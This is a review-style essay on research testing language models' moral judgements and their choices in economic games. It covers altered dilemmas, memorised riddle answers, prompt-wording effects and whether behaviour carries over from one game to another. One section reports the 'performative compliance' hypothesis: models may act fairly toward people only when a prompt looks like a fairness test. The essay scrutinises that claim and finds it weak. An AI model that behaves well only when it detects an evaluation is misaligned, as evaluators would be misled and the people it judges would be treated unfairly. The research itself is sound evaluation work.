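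Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of the content of the human lists, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's lists covered 86%. Yet Llama's ordinary answers to the same dilemmas met only 54% of the human criteria. Llama could produce far more relevant considerations than it used, like the models that had information about their opponents and didn't act on it.

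Zhu and Lazar take their results as evidence that models can weigh considerations, not only list them. The scores give this limited support, because both versions of the benchmark reward a model for *writing* about how considerations interact. A model could meet the criterion by explaining that honesty matters less when the truth would badly hurt a friend, yet still recommend honesty however much the friend would suffer.

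## What happens when a familiar dilemma is changed?

Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on unusual cases and also changing the morally relevant and irrelevant details of a dilemma. Several experiments have made similar changes to ordinary dilemmas. Some change the meaning by altering only a few words, while others reword the dilemma without changing what it means.

### Nearly the same words, a different meaning

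In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too similar to text the model had seen in training. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios, sometimes only one letter, so that the meaning was quite different.

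In all, 374 people rated either the original or the altered scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model with further training on about 10 million human answers from 160 experiments. These are some of the average ratings before and after the change:

| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
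|---|---|---|
| **Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners** | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| **Cut off a local elder's beard to shame → shave him** | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| **Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito** | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| **Paid off debts before buying things for themselves → food for their children** | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
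| **Set traps to kill stray cats → rats** | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's average rating crossed zero in eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur's extensive training on human answers therefore made little difference to how far its ratings moved.

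The models' correlations with people fell sharply:

| | Original scenarios | Altered scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| **Centaur** | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The high correlations are less impressive than they look because people rated every original scenario as clearly good or clearly bad. A rater who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people's average ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar problem in another experiment, where the ratings of GPT-4o and an older model correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations.

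If the crude rater ignored every change and repeated its earlier answers, its correlation with people's new averages would still be about 0.52. GPT-4o-mini responded to some changes, such as the one from cats to rats, but its overall correlation was about the same, at 0.53, so that figure doesn't by itself show partial understanding. Llama and Centaur matched people somewhat better.

People also disagreed more about the altered scenarios. Their ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93, which is large on this scale, so many people must have approved of it. Approving of the campaign is not a mistake in itself, but it's much harder to defend rating it almost the same as a campaign for innocent people.

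A July 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* found the same kind of failure in medical ethics. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the researchers work, Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered well-known cases and gave them to several commercial models. In one classic case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the doctors must decide whether to override them. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

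The researchers also altered a riddle in which a boy is injured in an accident with his father, and a surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The original answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the text stated that the surgeon was the boy's father.

In the transfusion case, the refusal was the only reason to override anyone, yet the models still gave the same recommendation when it was removed. This mistake might do little harm, since the child gets the blood either way.

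### Misreading, correcting or remembering?

GPT-4o-mini rated each scenario ten times, and its ratings of paying debts before buying food for one's children had a standard deviation of only 0.06. It made the same mistake almost every time. Random misreading can't explain that, though the model could have overlooked the same words each time.

Another possible explanation, that a model treats the changed word as a typing error, doesn't fit the evidence well. Answering the question the user probably meant is often helpful, but Schröder and colleagues warned both people and models that some words might be surprising and that these were not errors. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely moved when "shame" became "shave", which could be a typing error, but it also barely moved when "neighbour" became "mosquito", which hardly anyone would type by accident.

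The explanation is more plausible for the transfusion case, because it makes little sense to ask about overriding parents who have agreed. A model could reasonably treat the question as a mistake, though a good answer would point that out. Researchers could check by first asking the model whether the parents consented. If it answered yes and still recommended overriding them, it would have identified their consent but not used it in its recommendation.

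The models may also have remembered the usual answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that models given 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles reproduced stock solutions that no longer fitted. The best evidence that memory is responsible comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is simply that Monday follows Sunday.

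Nine models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. The models had looked for a trick in about 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues then gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. Careless reading alone would not explain why remembering the original well made the altered version harder.

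People who know a riddle by heart might make the same mistake. The researchers excluded the few answers from people who had seen the riddles before, so the experiment mostly compared models that knew the riddles with people who didn't. The results are good evidence that familiarity misleads models, but weaker evidence that it misleads them more than it would mislead people.

The models' age can't be the whole explanation. Schröder and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, but among them, the newer GPT-4o-mini responded less to the changes than GPT-3.5 did. The riddle experiment included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops in accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and got 91% right across both sets.

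None of the nine models reasoned before answering, so they might have done better with reasoning turned on. Riddles also aren't moral decisions, so a model that looks for a trick in a riddle about a cowboy's journey may still notice that the prisoner in a moral dilemma is guilty.

### Different words, the same meaning

A model can also fail by changing its answer when nothing important has changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested for this on 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had another model rewrite each post in several ways, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was to blame. The possible verdicts included the narrator, the other person, everyone and no one.

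Small edits to a post, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is no more than one would expect from asking again without any edits, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13% of posts when they judged the same text three times. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of the verdicts.

The narrator's viewpoint may not be the main reason the verdicts changed. The researchers also made a version that stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?" This changed 21.3% of the verdicts. Most of the effect could therefore come from removing signs of the forum, which has its own customs for assigning blame. Some of the changes may also have been reasonable, because being at fault is not quite the same as deserving the forum's ruder label.

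The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered about as much. On 100 unaltered posts, 22.5% of verdicts changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate block of text that developers use to tell a model how to behave. The figure was 39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude. Moving the instructions adds no information about the dilemma, so these changed verdicts are harder to justify than those that followed a retelling. Models that reasoned first were also affected. On a larger set that included rewritten posts, changing how the verdict was requested altered 19.4% of the verdicts of four reasoning models.

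Many of the verdicts that changed were close calls. When a model had originally blamed nobody, rewriting the post changed its verdict 54% of the time, compared with 9% when it had blamed the other person. People might also change their minds about close calls, but the experiment compared the models only with their own earlier verdicts, not with people.

### Stating who someone is, or leaving it to a puzzle

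In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) used 100 everyday dilemmas and varied only how they conveyed a person's gender and race to a model (they counted Muslim as a race). In one dilemma, a teacher finds out that a close friend, also a teacher, is bullying students, and must report the friend or stay silent.

The friend could be any of four people, A to D. One version of the prompt stated each person's identity, for example "woman, Hispanic". Another gave clues from which the model could work out the same identities, such as "A and B have the same gender" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian". The model then chose what the teacher should do in each of the four cases.

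The measure compares the model's choice when the dilemma omits everyone's identity with its choice when the dilemma says who the friend is. Three annotators marked which option was better for the person described, which here is staying silent. A switch from silence to reporting counts as a decision against the friend, and the opposite switch counts as one in the friend's favour. The "against" rate is the share of initially favourable choices that switched, and the "in favour" rate is the share of initially unfavourable choices that switched.

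These are the averages for 13 models and three gender groups, using the hardest puzzles:

| | Identity stated | Identity in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched against the person** | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| **Switched in the person's favour** | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| **Favour minus against** | +2.1 | −1.4 |

The puzzle raised the rate of decisions against the person by 4.4 percentage points and the rate in their favour by only 0.9. Shafiei and colleagues call this performative compliance. They think that training has taught models to treat people fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test, and that this protection weakens when the label disappears because it depends on the label rather than the person's identity.

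Careless reading can't explain the shift, because the models worked out both gender and race correctly 91 to 100% of the time on the hardest puzzles, and leaving out the failures didn't change the result.

It's less clear that the models became less fair. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described plays a bad role, and the ethically right action is not the one that benefits them. For example, reporting a bully counts as a decision against the bully, but most people would say it's right. Also, if fairness means identity should make no difference, the ideal score is zero, and −1.4 is slightly closer to that than +2.1. One could equally say that stating someone's identity made the models too lenient.

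The shift was also similar across groups. The score fell by 3.2 points for men and 3.7 for women, and by 2.9 for white people and 3.3 for Black people. If models had learned to protect particular groups whenever a label appeared, those groups' scores should have fallen much more than the others' when the label was removed.

The effect is also small in absolute terms. With no identity given, the models chose the option that benefited the person in 28 to 48% of the dilemmas. For a model that did so in 35 of 100 dilemmas, the average increases amount to about 1.5 more decisions against the person and 0.6 more in their favour, a net change of roughly one decision in a hundred.

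### Does the puzzle itself change the answer?

Solving a logic puzzle is extra work, which could change a model's moral choices whatever the puzzle is about. Shafiei and colleagues tested this in six models by making the puzzles about favourite numbers and letters, so that first names, such as Emily or Jamal, were the only clues to gender and race. If the extra work caused the shift in choices, these irrelevant puzzles should have caused the same shift.

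The irrelevant puzzles caused 85% of the shift in Qwen3 VL 8B, 88% in Llama 3.1 8B and 100% in Ministral 8B. These three small models had some of the largest shifts in the main experiment, so the largest shifts are weak evidence about hidden labels. The puzzles caused only 19% of the shift in DeepSeek V3.2 and 33% in Gemini 3 Flash. In Grok 4.1, they moved the score in the opposite direction.

The results for DeepSeek and Gemini best support the idea that labels matter, but a test with names and no puzzle complicates them. When names replaced the stated identities, DeepSeek's score hardly changed, while Gemini's fell from +11.4 to −17.5. However, Gemini scored +10.4 on prompts that used the same pool of names and added an irrelevant puzzle. If hiding the labels had made Gemini treat people worse, adding a puzzle about favourite numbers should not have reversed the drop.

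The original shift also appeared in some newer models. The score fell by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, and by 3.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash. It rose for three of the 13 models, slightly for Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-20B and by 4 points for GPT-4o.

Ordinary rephrasing may matter more than hiding the label. In a smaller test on 20 dilemmas, Gemini 3 Flash scored −24.8 when the question began "If individual X turns out to be" and +7.4 when it began "Imagine you have learned". Scores from so few dilemmas are noisy, but the difference is about ten times as large as Gemini's shift in the main experiment, and neither phrase gives a reason to treat the person differently.

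## Does a model's behaviour in one game carry over to another, as people's does?

Switching to a new game changes much more than rewording a familiar dilemma does. The payoffs, the number of players and the available moves can all differ, and a phrase that triggered a choice in one game may be missing from the next. Consistent behaviour across games is therefore some evidence that a preference or general rule guides a model's choices. People, the natural comparison, carry their behaviour from one game to another only partly.

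### How people carry habits between games

People who give more money away in one game tend to give more in others, and these differences between people last over time. Habit may partly explain this. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) proposed that people come to treat whatever behaviour usually succeeds around them as the right way to behave.

They tested this with 96 people, who first played about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In one group, each pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 1 unit, but if the partner stopped cooperating in return, the player could expect to lose far more. In the other group, the chance was 1 in 8 and the gain was 2 units, so a selfish player should always defect. Everyone then played one-shot games. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative group gave away 22.7% of their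 money and people from the other group gave 9.5%. In the trust game, receivers from the cooperative group returned 33.7% and those from the other group returned 22.1%.

People in the second group might have decided that everyone in the room was selfish and deserved little. To check, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version with 237 Americans in which the recipients had not played the earlier games. The gap remained, at 27.4% against 16.5%. Neither experiment had a group that skipped the first stage, so it is unclear whether cooperation raised giving or defection lowered it. In the laboratory, defection probably lowered it, because the 22.7% given after cooperation is close to what people normally give.

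Many people carried what they had learned in the repeated games over to the dictator game, where it no longer applied because the recipient can't repay a gift or retaliate. As the social heuristics hypothesis predicts, the first stage had no clear effect on the 31 people who correctly answered three maths questions with tempting wrong answers, but it clearly affected the other 65.

People who carry their behaviour from one game to another may therefore be misapplying a heuristic. Peysakhovich and Rand favour the explanation that the first game changed how much people wanted to help. If so, giving more was not a mistake.

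People's behaviour also carries over only to some decisions. How much people give doesn't predict the smallest offer they will accept in an ultimatum game. Peysakhovich and Rand found that the cooperative group was also more willing to pay to punish selfishness, but later research on groups with a central punisher found a spillover to giving and no direct spillover to punishing.

### Consistent people with simple rules

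Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, found a different kind of consistency. More than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games against random opponents. Two cooperators always got 10 points each, and two defectors got 5 each. If only one player cooperated, the defector got T points (5 to 15) and the cooperator got S (0 to 10). The combinations of T and S made 121 games, including prisoner's dilemmas (T above 10 and S below 5) and harmony games (T below 10 and S above 5), in which cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does.

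The researchers sorted the players into five types according to how they chose across games:

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimist** | 20% | T is below 10 |
| **Pessimist** | 21% | S is above 5 |
| **Envious** | 30% | S is at least as large as T |
| **Trustful** | 17% | Always |
| **Undefined** | 12% | At random |

Each of these rules ignores most of the payoffs. Suppose T is 9 and S is 8. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does (10 instead of 9 if they cooperate, 8 instead of 5 if they defect), but an envious player still defects to avoid ending up with less than the other player. These players are consistent across games because they apply the same heuristic to all of them, and their rules don't require any trade-offs.

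The mixture of types alone can produce a sensible-looking average. If everyone followed these rules exactly, 23% of people would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemmas and between 64% and 94% in the harmony games. The average over all 121 games would be 47%, close to the real players' 48%. Some agreement is inevitable because the types come from the same data, but people following simple rules could still produce the average, as they did in the invented charity group. A model that reproduces the human averages could be following simple rules too.

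### One model that matched people and one that matched theory

In November 2025, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, gave the same 121 games to three small open models. Each model played every game 20 times, with no description of a person to imitate. The researchers compared the cooperation rates with those of the Barcelona players and with the Nash equilibrium, which is game theory's prediction. The error in the table is the average squared difference from people's cooperation rates:

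| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Error against people | Correlation with theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 40% | 0.89 | 0.031 | 0.77 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 57% | 0.79 | 0.065 | 0.93 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 72% | 0.70 | 0.091 | 0.60 |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 50% | 0.78 | 0.096 | |

Llama behaved most like people, and Qwen came closest to what theory predicts. Mistral resembled neither and cooperated mostly when T was at most 10, much as the optimists did.

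The Nash equilibrium is a weak baseline, however. The published figures imply that someone who guessed a 48% cooperation rate for every game would have had an error of about 0.04, less than half the equilibrium's and not much worse than Llama's. Llama's main strength was identifying which games people cooperate in more, but it exaggerated the differences. Its cooperation rates varied about one and a half times as much from game to game as people's did.

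When Llama answered with a single letter, its cooperation looked almost random. It matched the human pattern only after Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked for a long answer, guided the model through comparing the payoffs, and had Qwen reject answers with errors in logic or arithmetic. They tried several versions of the guidance and of the rejection instructions, and kept those that produced the most cooperation in games where S was at least as large as T. Cooperating is the sensible choice in nearly all of those games, so this was a reasonable check on the model's logic. But people also cooperate most in those games, so the selection probably helped Llama match the human pattern.

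Llama's choices seem to follow two simple comparisons. It cooperated most when S was at least as large as T, which is the rule that envious players follow, even though, according to its prompt, the difference in points had no effect on the prize. In the other games, it cooperated less when T was above 10. Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that people and models both rely on heuristics in these games, and that Llama may have learned to imitate human ones.

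They then had Llama play 320 new games, with S and T each ranging from 0 to 20, and preregistered its choices as predictions of what people would choose. Because the games were new, Llama could not have memorised published human results for them. The study includes no human results for these games, so the predictions remain untested.

New games are most useful when the theories make different predictions about them. If T is 2 and S is 1, for example, everyone cooperates at the equilibrium, which the researchers calculated by starting with half the players cooperating and letting the more successful choice spread. The rules of the five human types predict 43% cooperation. Llama's choices in games of this kind looked close to random. The human types' rules would be harder for Llama to beat than the Nash equilibrium, because they were designed to describe people.

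### The same models without the guidance

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) found that models behaved much less like people. No model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell in the human range of 20 to 50%, and ten of eleven models did not show the decline in contributions seen when people play public goods games.

This benchmark included all three models from the Barcelona comparison. In its prisoner's dilemmas, Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 94% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B cooperated 100%. Qwen had closely followed the Nash equilibrium in the Barcelona comparison, and the equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

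The benchmark's game lasted ten rounds, so a player had some reason to keep its partner cooperating. The models also answered without being guided through the payoffs, which can matter. In the same benchmark, asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference changed Qwen2.5's behaviour.

The benchmark also allows a comparison that the report of averages hides, because each model played several games. These are some of the results, with the human figures that the benchmark used:

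| | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, first round | Public goods, last round | Ultimatum, share offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 20–50% | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 95% | 15% | 0% | 49% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **Qwen1.5-7B** | 7% | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 100% | 50% | 99% | 22% |

People who are generous in one game are usually generous in the next, but the models show no such pattern. Across the eleven models, the correlation between cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and contributing in the last round of the public goods game is about −0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models.

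Qwen3-4B's choices are especially hard to explain with a single preference. In the public goods game, contributing a point lowers the player's own payoff by 0.6 points and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2, so contributing is worthwhile if the player's weight on others' payoffs, w, is above 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to defect should cooperate if w is above 0.25. Qwen3-4B always contributed everything in the public goods game and never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. No fixed w produces both results, so it must have treated the games differently for some other reason.

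### Starting like people, then drifting away

In the first round, eight of the eleven models matched the human average contribution, within a margin the researcher had set in advance, but by the last round none did. A simple program that contributes when others contribute matched people better than almost all of the models did, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

The option to punish other players raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 53 percentage points. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. A model can apparently reproduce a familiar opening move without responding to other players as people do in the rest of the game.

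Some changes that should have made no difference also affected the models' choices. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Any estimate of such a model's preferences would partly measure the effect of the order in which the researcher listed the options.

### When the familiar answer stops paying

The benchmark included versions of the games in which the usual human behaviour is no longer profitable. In an altered ultimatum game, a player who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. A player who cares only about points should then refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. The models faced a fixed set of offers, from 10 to 50 points, in both the ordinary and altered games.

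R1-Distill, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, was the only reasoning model of the twelve and the only model to set its cut-off where the payoffs required. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even an offer of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its cut-off from 33 points to 10 when it should have raised it.

Qwen3-32B refused offers of 30 or less and accepted 33 and 37, although refusing those would have earned slightly more. The benchmark presents this as the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because people are often said to refuse offers below about a third. There is another explanation if refusing still leaves the proposer with nothing. In that case, a responder who accepts 33 gives up 7 points and the proposer gets 67, while one who accepts 30 gives up 10 and the proposer gets 70. A player with a w between about 0.10 and 0.14 would accept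 33 and refuse 30.

That player would also accept every offer in the ordinary game, where Qwen3-32B showed no cut-off. It would keep its points in the public goods game, as Qwen3-32B did by the last round, and it might cooperate in most rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma to keep its partner cooperating. So Qwen3-32B could have been more consistent across games than it looks.

Another altered version of the prisoner's dilemma counts against this generous reading. In it, cooperating earned more in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in an ordinary repeated game, because the other player can no longer retaliate, but here it only lost points. The model seems to have carried a habit into a game where it no longer helped, somewhat as people did in Peysakhovich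 and Rand's experiment.

All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models. The human figures come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and people elsewhere can play quite differently.

### Fitting one game to predict another

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested transfer more directly in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They fitted a formula to a model's choices in one game, then used it unchanged to predict the same model's choices in another.

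The study used three games, in which the model and a scripted partner each received 10 tokens per round for up to five rounds. In the public goods game, contributing reduces the player's own payoff but increases the total. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold. In the common-pool dilemma, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse if they take too much. The prompt described how the partner would behave. Choices also changed an environmental score that was separate from the money.

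The first part of the formula describes what the model wants:

value = m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × gap between the two + e × environmental score

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to one. A negative q means the player likes inequality. The altruism parameter, a, is the partner's share of the player's concern about money, and w equals a/(1 − a).

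The second part describes how imperfectly the model acts on these values. The model may not always choose the option with the highest value, and it may discount or ignore the future, tend to repeat its last move, and occasionally choose at random. Abels and colleagues estimated both parts together because a mistake can otherwise be misread as a preference.

A simplified example shows the difficulty. Two players care only about money and can contribute either 10 tokens or none. A contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor. The first player has an a of 0.6 but chooses carelessly, and the second has an a of 0.5 but is twice as sensitive to differences in value:

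| Each token gives the partner | More altruistic, less precise | Less altruistic, more precise |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | Contributes 88% of the time | Contributes 88% of the time |
| **0.45** | Contributes 75% of the time | Contributes 62% of the time |

Because results from the first game alone could not distinguish these players, Abels and colleagues used 500 versions of each game, with different payoffs, lengths and partners. They acknowledge that fitting the two parts jointly still doesn't guarantee that preferences and errors are each assigned to the correct part.

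### How well the predictions transferred

The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They fitted a formula to each model's choices in one game and used it to predict the model's most likely move in another. They compared these predictions with those based on an imaginary player that had the intended preferences and almost always made the best choice. The formula was at least as accurate in most cases, including every case where it predicted moves in the collective-risk dilemma. It was slightly less accurate when predicting Qwen's moves in the common-pool dilemma and when predicting Muse's public goods choices from its common-pool choices.

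The transferred formula also gave higher probabilities to the moves the models made, but this is less impressive because the imaginary player almost never errs and so gives nearly zero probability to any move that would be an error. The formula predicted overall payoffs with mixed success. The collective-risk dilemma was the best game to learn from for all three models, perhaps because it shares features with both of the other games.

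These results depend heavily on where the preferences came from. Abels and colleagues set them with persona instructions, such as telling a model to care only about its own money or to give equal weight to its own and others' money. They used 24 personas, and calculated the transfer results from the 23 that had clear intended weights. Each persona applied in all three games, so a model with no stable preferences of its own could still do well by following the same instruction each time.

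Following a general instruction in different games takes ability, because the model has to work out which moves serve the stated priorities. The fitted weights followed the intended ones closely overall, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game, but the model didn't always succeed. The persona told to care only about the environment had an average fitted environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

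The study also doesn't show how much of the successful prediction came from the particular persona. One way to check would be to predict each persona's choices using the formula fitted to a different persona. If those predictions were nearly as accurate, much of the transfer would come from general features of the games or from the model's habits, such as repeating its last move.

### What the models did without a persona

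Abels and colleagues also ran the games with no persona, which better shows the models' own tendencies. Each model's fitted altruism and concern for equality were close to zero in all three games, so by these measures the models were quite consistent from game to game. Their concern for the environment was less stable, and was higher in the collective-risk dilemma than in the common-pool dilemma for all three models.

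This consistency disappeared in simpler tasks, such as choosing how to divide money with someone who makes no decision. In these tasks, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and the other person's money, and much more weight to the environment. Abels and colleagues used those answers to predict the last round of each game, where planning ahead can't matter. The models earned more for themselves than predicted in all nine combinations of model and game.

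Simple giving tasks do predict how people behave in other games, but that finding isn't quite parallel to the models' apparent failure to transfer. People who give more than average in one task also tend to do so in another, which can be true even if everyone becomes more selfish in the second. The results without a persona instead compare each model's *level* of concern in the two settings. A fair human comparison would put people through the same tasks and games and fit the same formula to their choices.

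It is also unclear why the models changed. The simple tasks may have triggered a habit of dividing things equally, as the dictator game seems to do in other models. Or the many numbers and rules in the games may have made the models concentrate on their own score. Each game had only one wording, so the study can't separate these explanations.

### Predicting, imitating and choosing

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears if we distinguish three abilities: predicting what people will do, acting like a particular kind of person when asked, and applying the same priorities in different games without being assigned any. A model may have one of these abilities without the others, just as an economist who always defects can still predict that half the players will cooperate, and a selfish actor can play a generous character convincingly.

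Cera Palatsi and colleagues' results mainly concern prediction. They had Llama make its own choices in the games and used its cooperation rates as forecasts for a population, rather than asking it to forecast human behaviour. Such forecasts can be accurate even if no single run of the model resembles a person. Someone who is envious in one game is likely to be envious in the next, but 20 separate answers to each game can't show whether Llama is consistent in this way. A model could also predict people's behaviour well but play differently itself, so asking it directly what share of people would cooperate might give better forecasts.

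The persona results in Abels and colleagues' study show how models act when instructed, and results from the agent-society benchmark are consistent with them. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B normally cooperated 100% of the time, and a self-interested persona reduced that to zero. Models can follow persona instructions well even when their behaviour without a persona is far from human.

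The evidence that models choose consistently by default is the weakest, though they can be very consistent within a single type of task. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B divide 100 points between themselves and another player 25 times, with different exchange rates for the two players' points. The models' average consistency scores ranged from 0.968 to 0.999, where 1 means that one set of preferences could explain every choice. People in similar experiments averaged between 0.860 and 0.967.

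This test does vary how much the points given away are worth to the recipient, but a player can still score high without making a trade-off. A player who kept all 100 points every time would score exactly 1, and so would one who always gave away 50. The consistency was also sensitive to the answer format. When Wang and colleagues replaced open-ended answers with a list of options, all four models' choices changed significantly in about half of a set of games that included the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games.

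Separating the abilities still leaves open how Llama and Qwen2.5 behave by default. Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave them no persona, and the benchmark's standard prompt used only a plain, neutral one, so both sets of results could reasonably be taken to show default behaviour. For such models, that term may not mean much without specifying how the question was asked and whether the model reasoned first.

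None of these experiments tested for the spillover that Peysakhovich and Rand found in people. Abels and colleagues, for example, started every game in a fresh conversation so that nothing could carry over. To test for it, researchers could have a model play 50 rounds in a cooperative or a hostile setting and then, in the same conversation, divide money with a stranger. Other copies of the model could read a record of the same 50 rounds, presented as a game between two other players, before dividing the money. If reading the record changed giving as much as playing did, the effect would come from the text in the conversation and not from having played.

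## Can training or instruction produce judgement that transfers?

Language models' own habits carry over unreliably from game to game, so researchers have tried to improve their choices through training or instructions in the prompt. Some teach only the answers, some teach a formula for weighing payoffs, and some teach reasons. The test has to differ enough from the training to reveal whether a model relies on a learned cue. Moving the shapes, for example, revealed that the network meant to tell stars from moons relied on their position. Dickerson and colleagues tested the models they had trained on kidney choices only on more kidney choices, so their results provide little evidence about transfer.

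### Teaching a payoff formula

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) began with GPT-4o, which hardly responded to payoffs in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. When GPT-4o moved first, it cooperated between 94% and 100% of the time across six versions with different payoffs. People cooperated between 18% and 43% of the time, and more often when cooperation paid better. When the prompt described the model as self-interested or as partly moral, it still cooperated a great deal and did not adjust properly to the payoffs.

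The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on 400 examples each, using a formula with one adjustable weight, κ:

value of a strategy = (1 − κ) × expected payoff against a typical player + κ × payoff if the other player used the same strategy

A strategy covers what to do when moving first and how to answer each move when moving second. The second half of the formula expresses Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Unlike the weight w used earlier, it never counts the other player's payoff. The selfish copy learned from examples with κ at 0, and the moral copy from examples with κ at 0.5.

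In one training example, two cooperators get 81 points each and two defectors get 38 each. A lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. Lu and colleagues took the typical player from an experiment with people, who cooperated 28% of the time after the other player cooperated and 11% of the time after a defection. Cooperating first is therefore worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or 47.2 points, and defecting first is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38, or 43.7. A selfish player who moves second should always defect, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. Typical players cooperate 33% of the time when they move first, and each player has an even chance of doing so, which gives these values:

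| Strategy | Against a typical player | If both players use it | Value with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate first, but defect when second** | **51.2** | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| **Cooperate first, and copy the other player when second** | 49.7 | **81.0** | **65.3** |
| **Always defect** | 49.4 | 38.0 | 43.7 |

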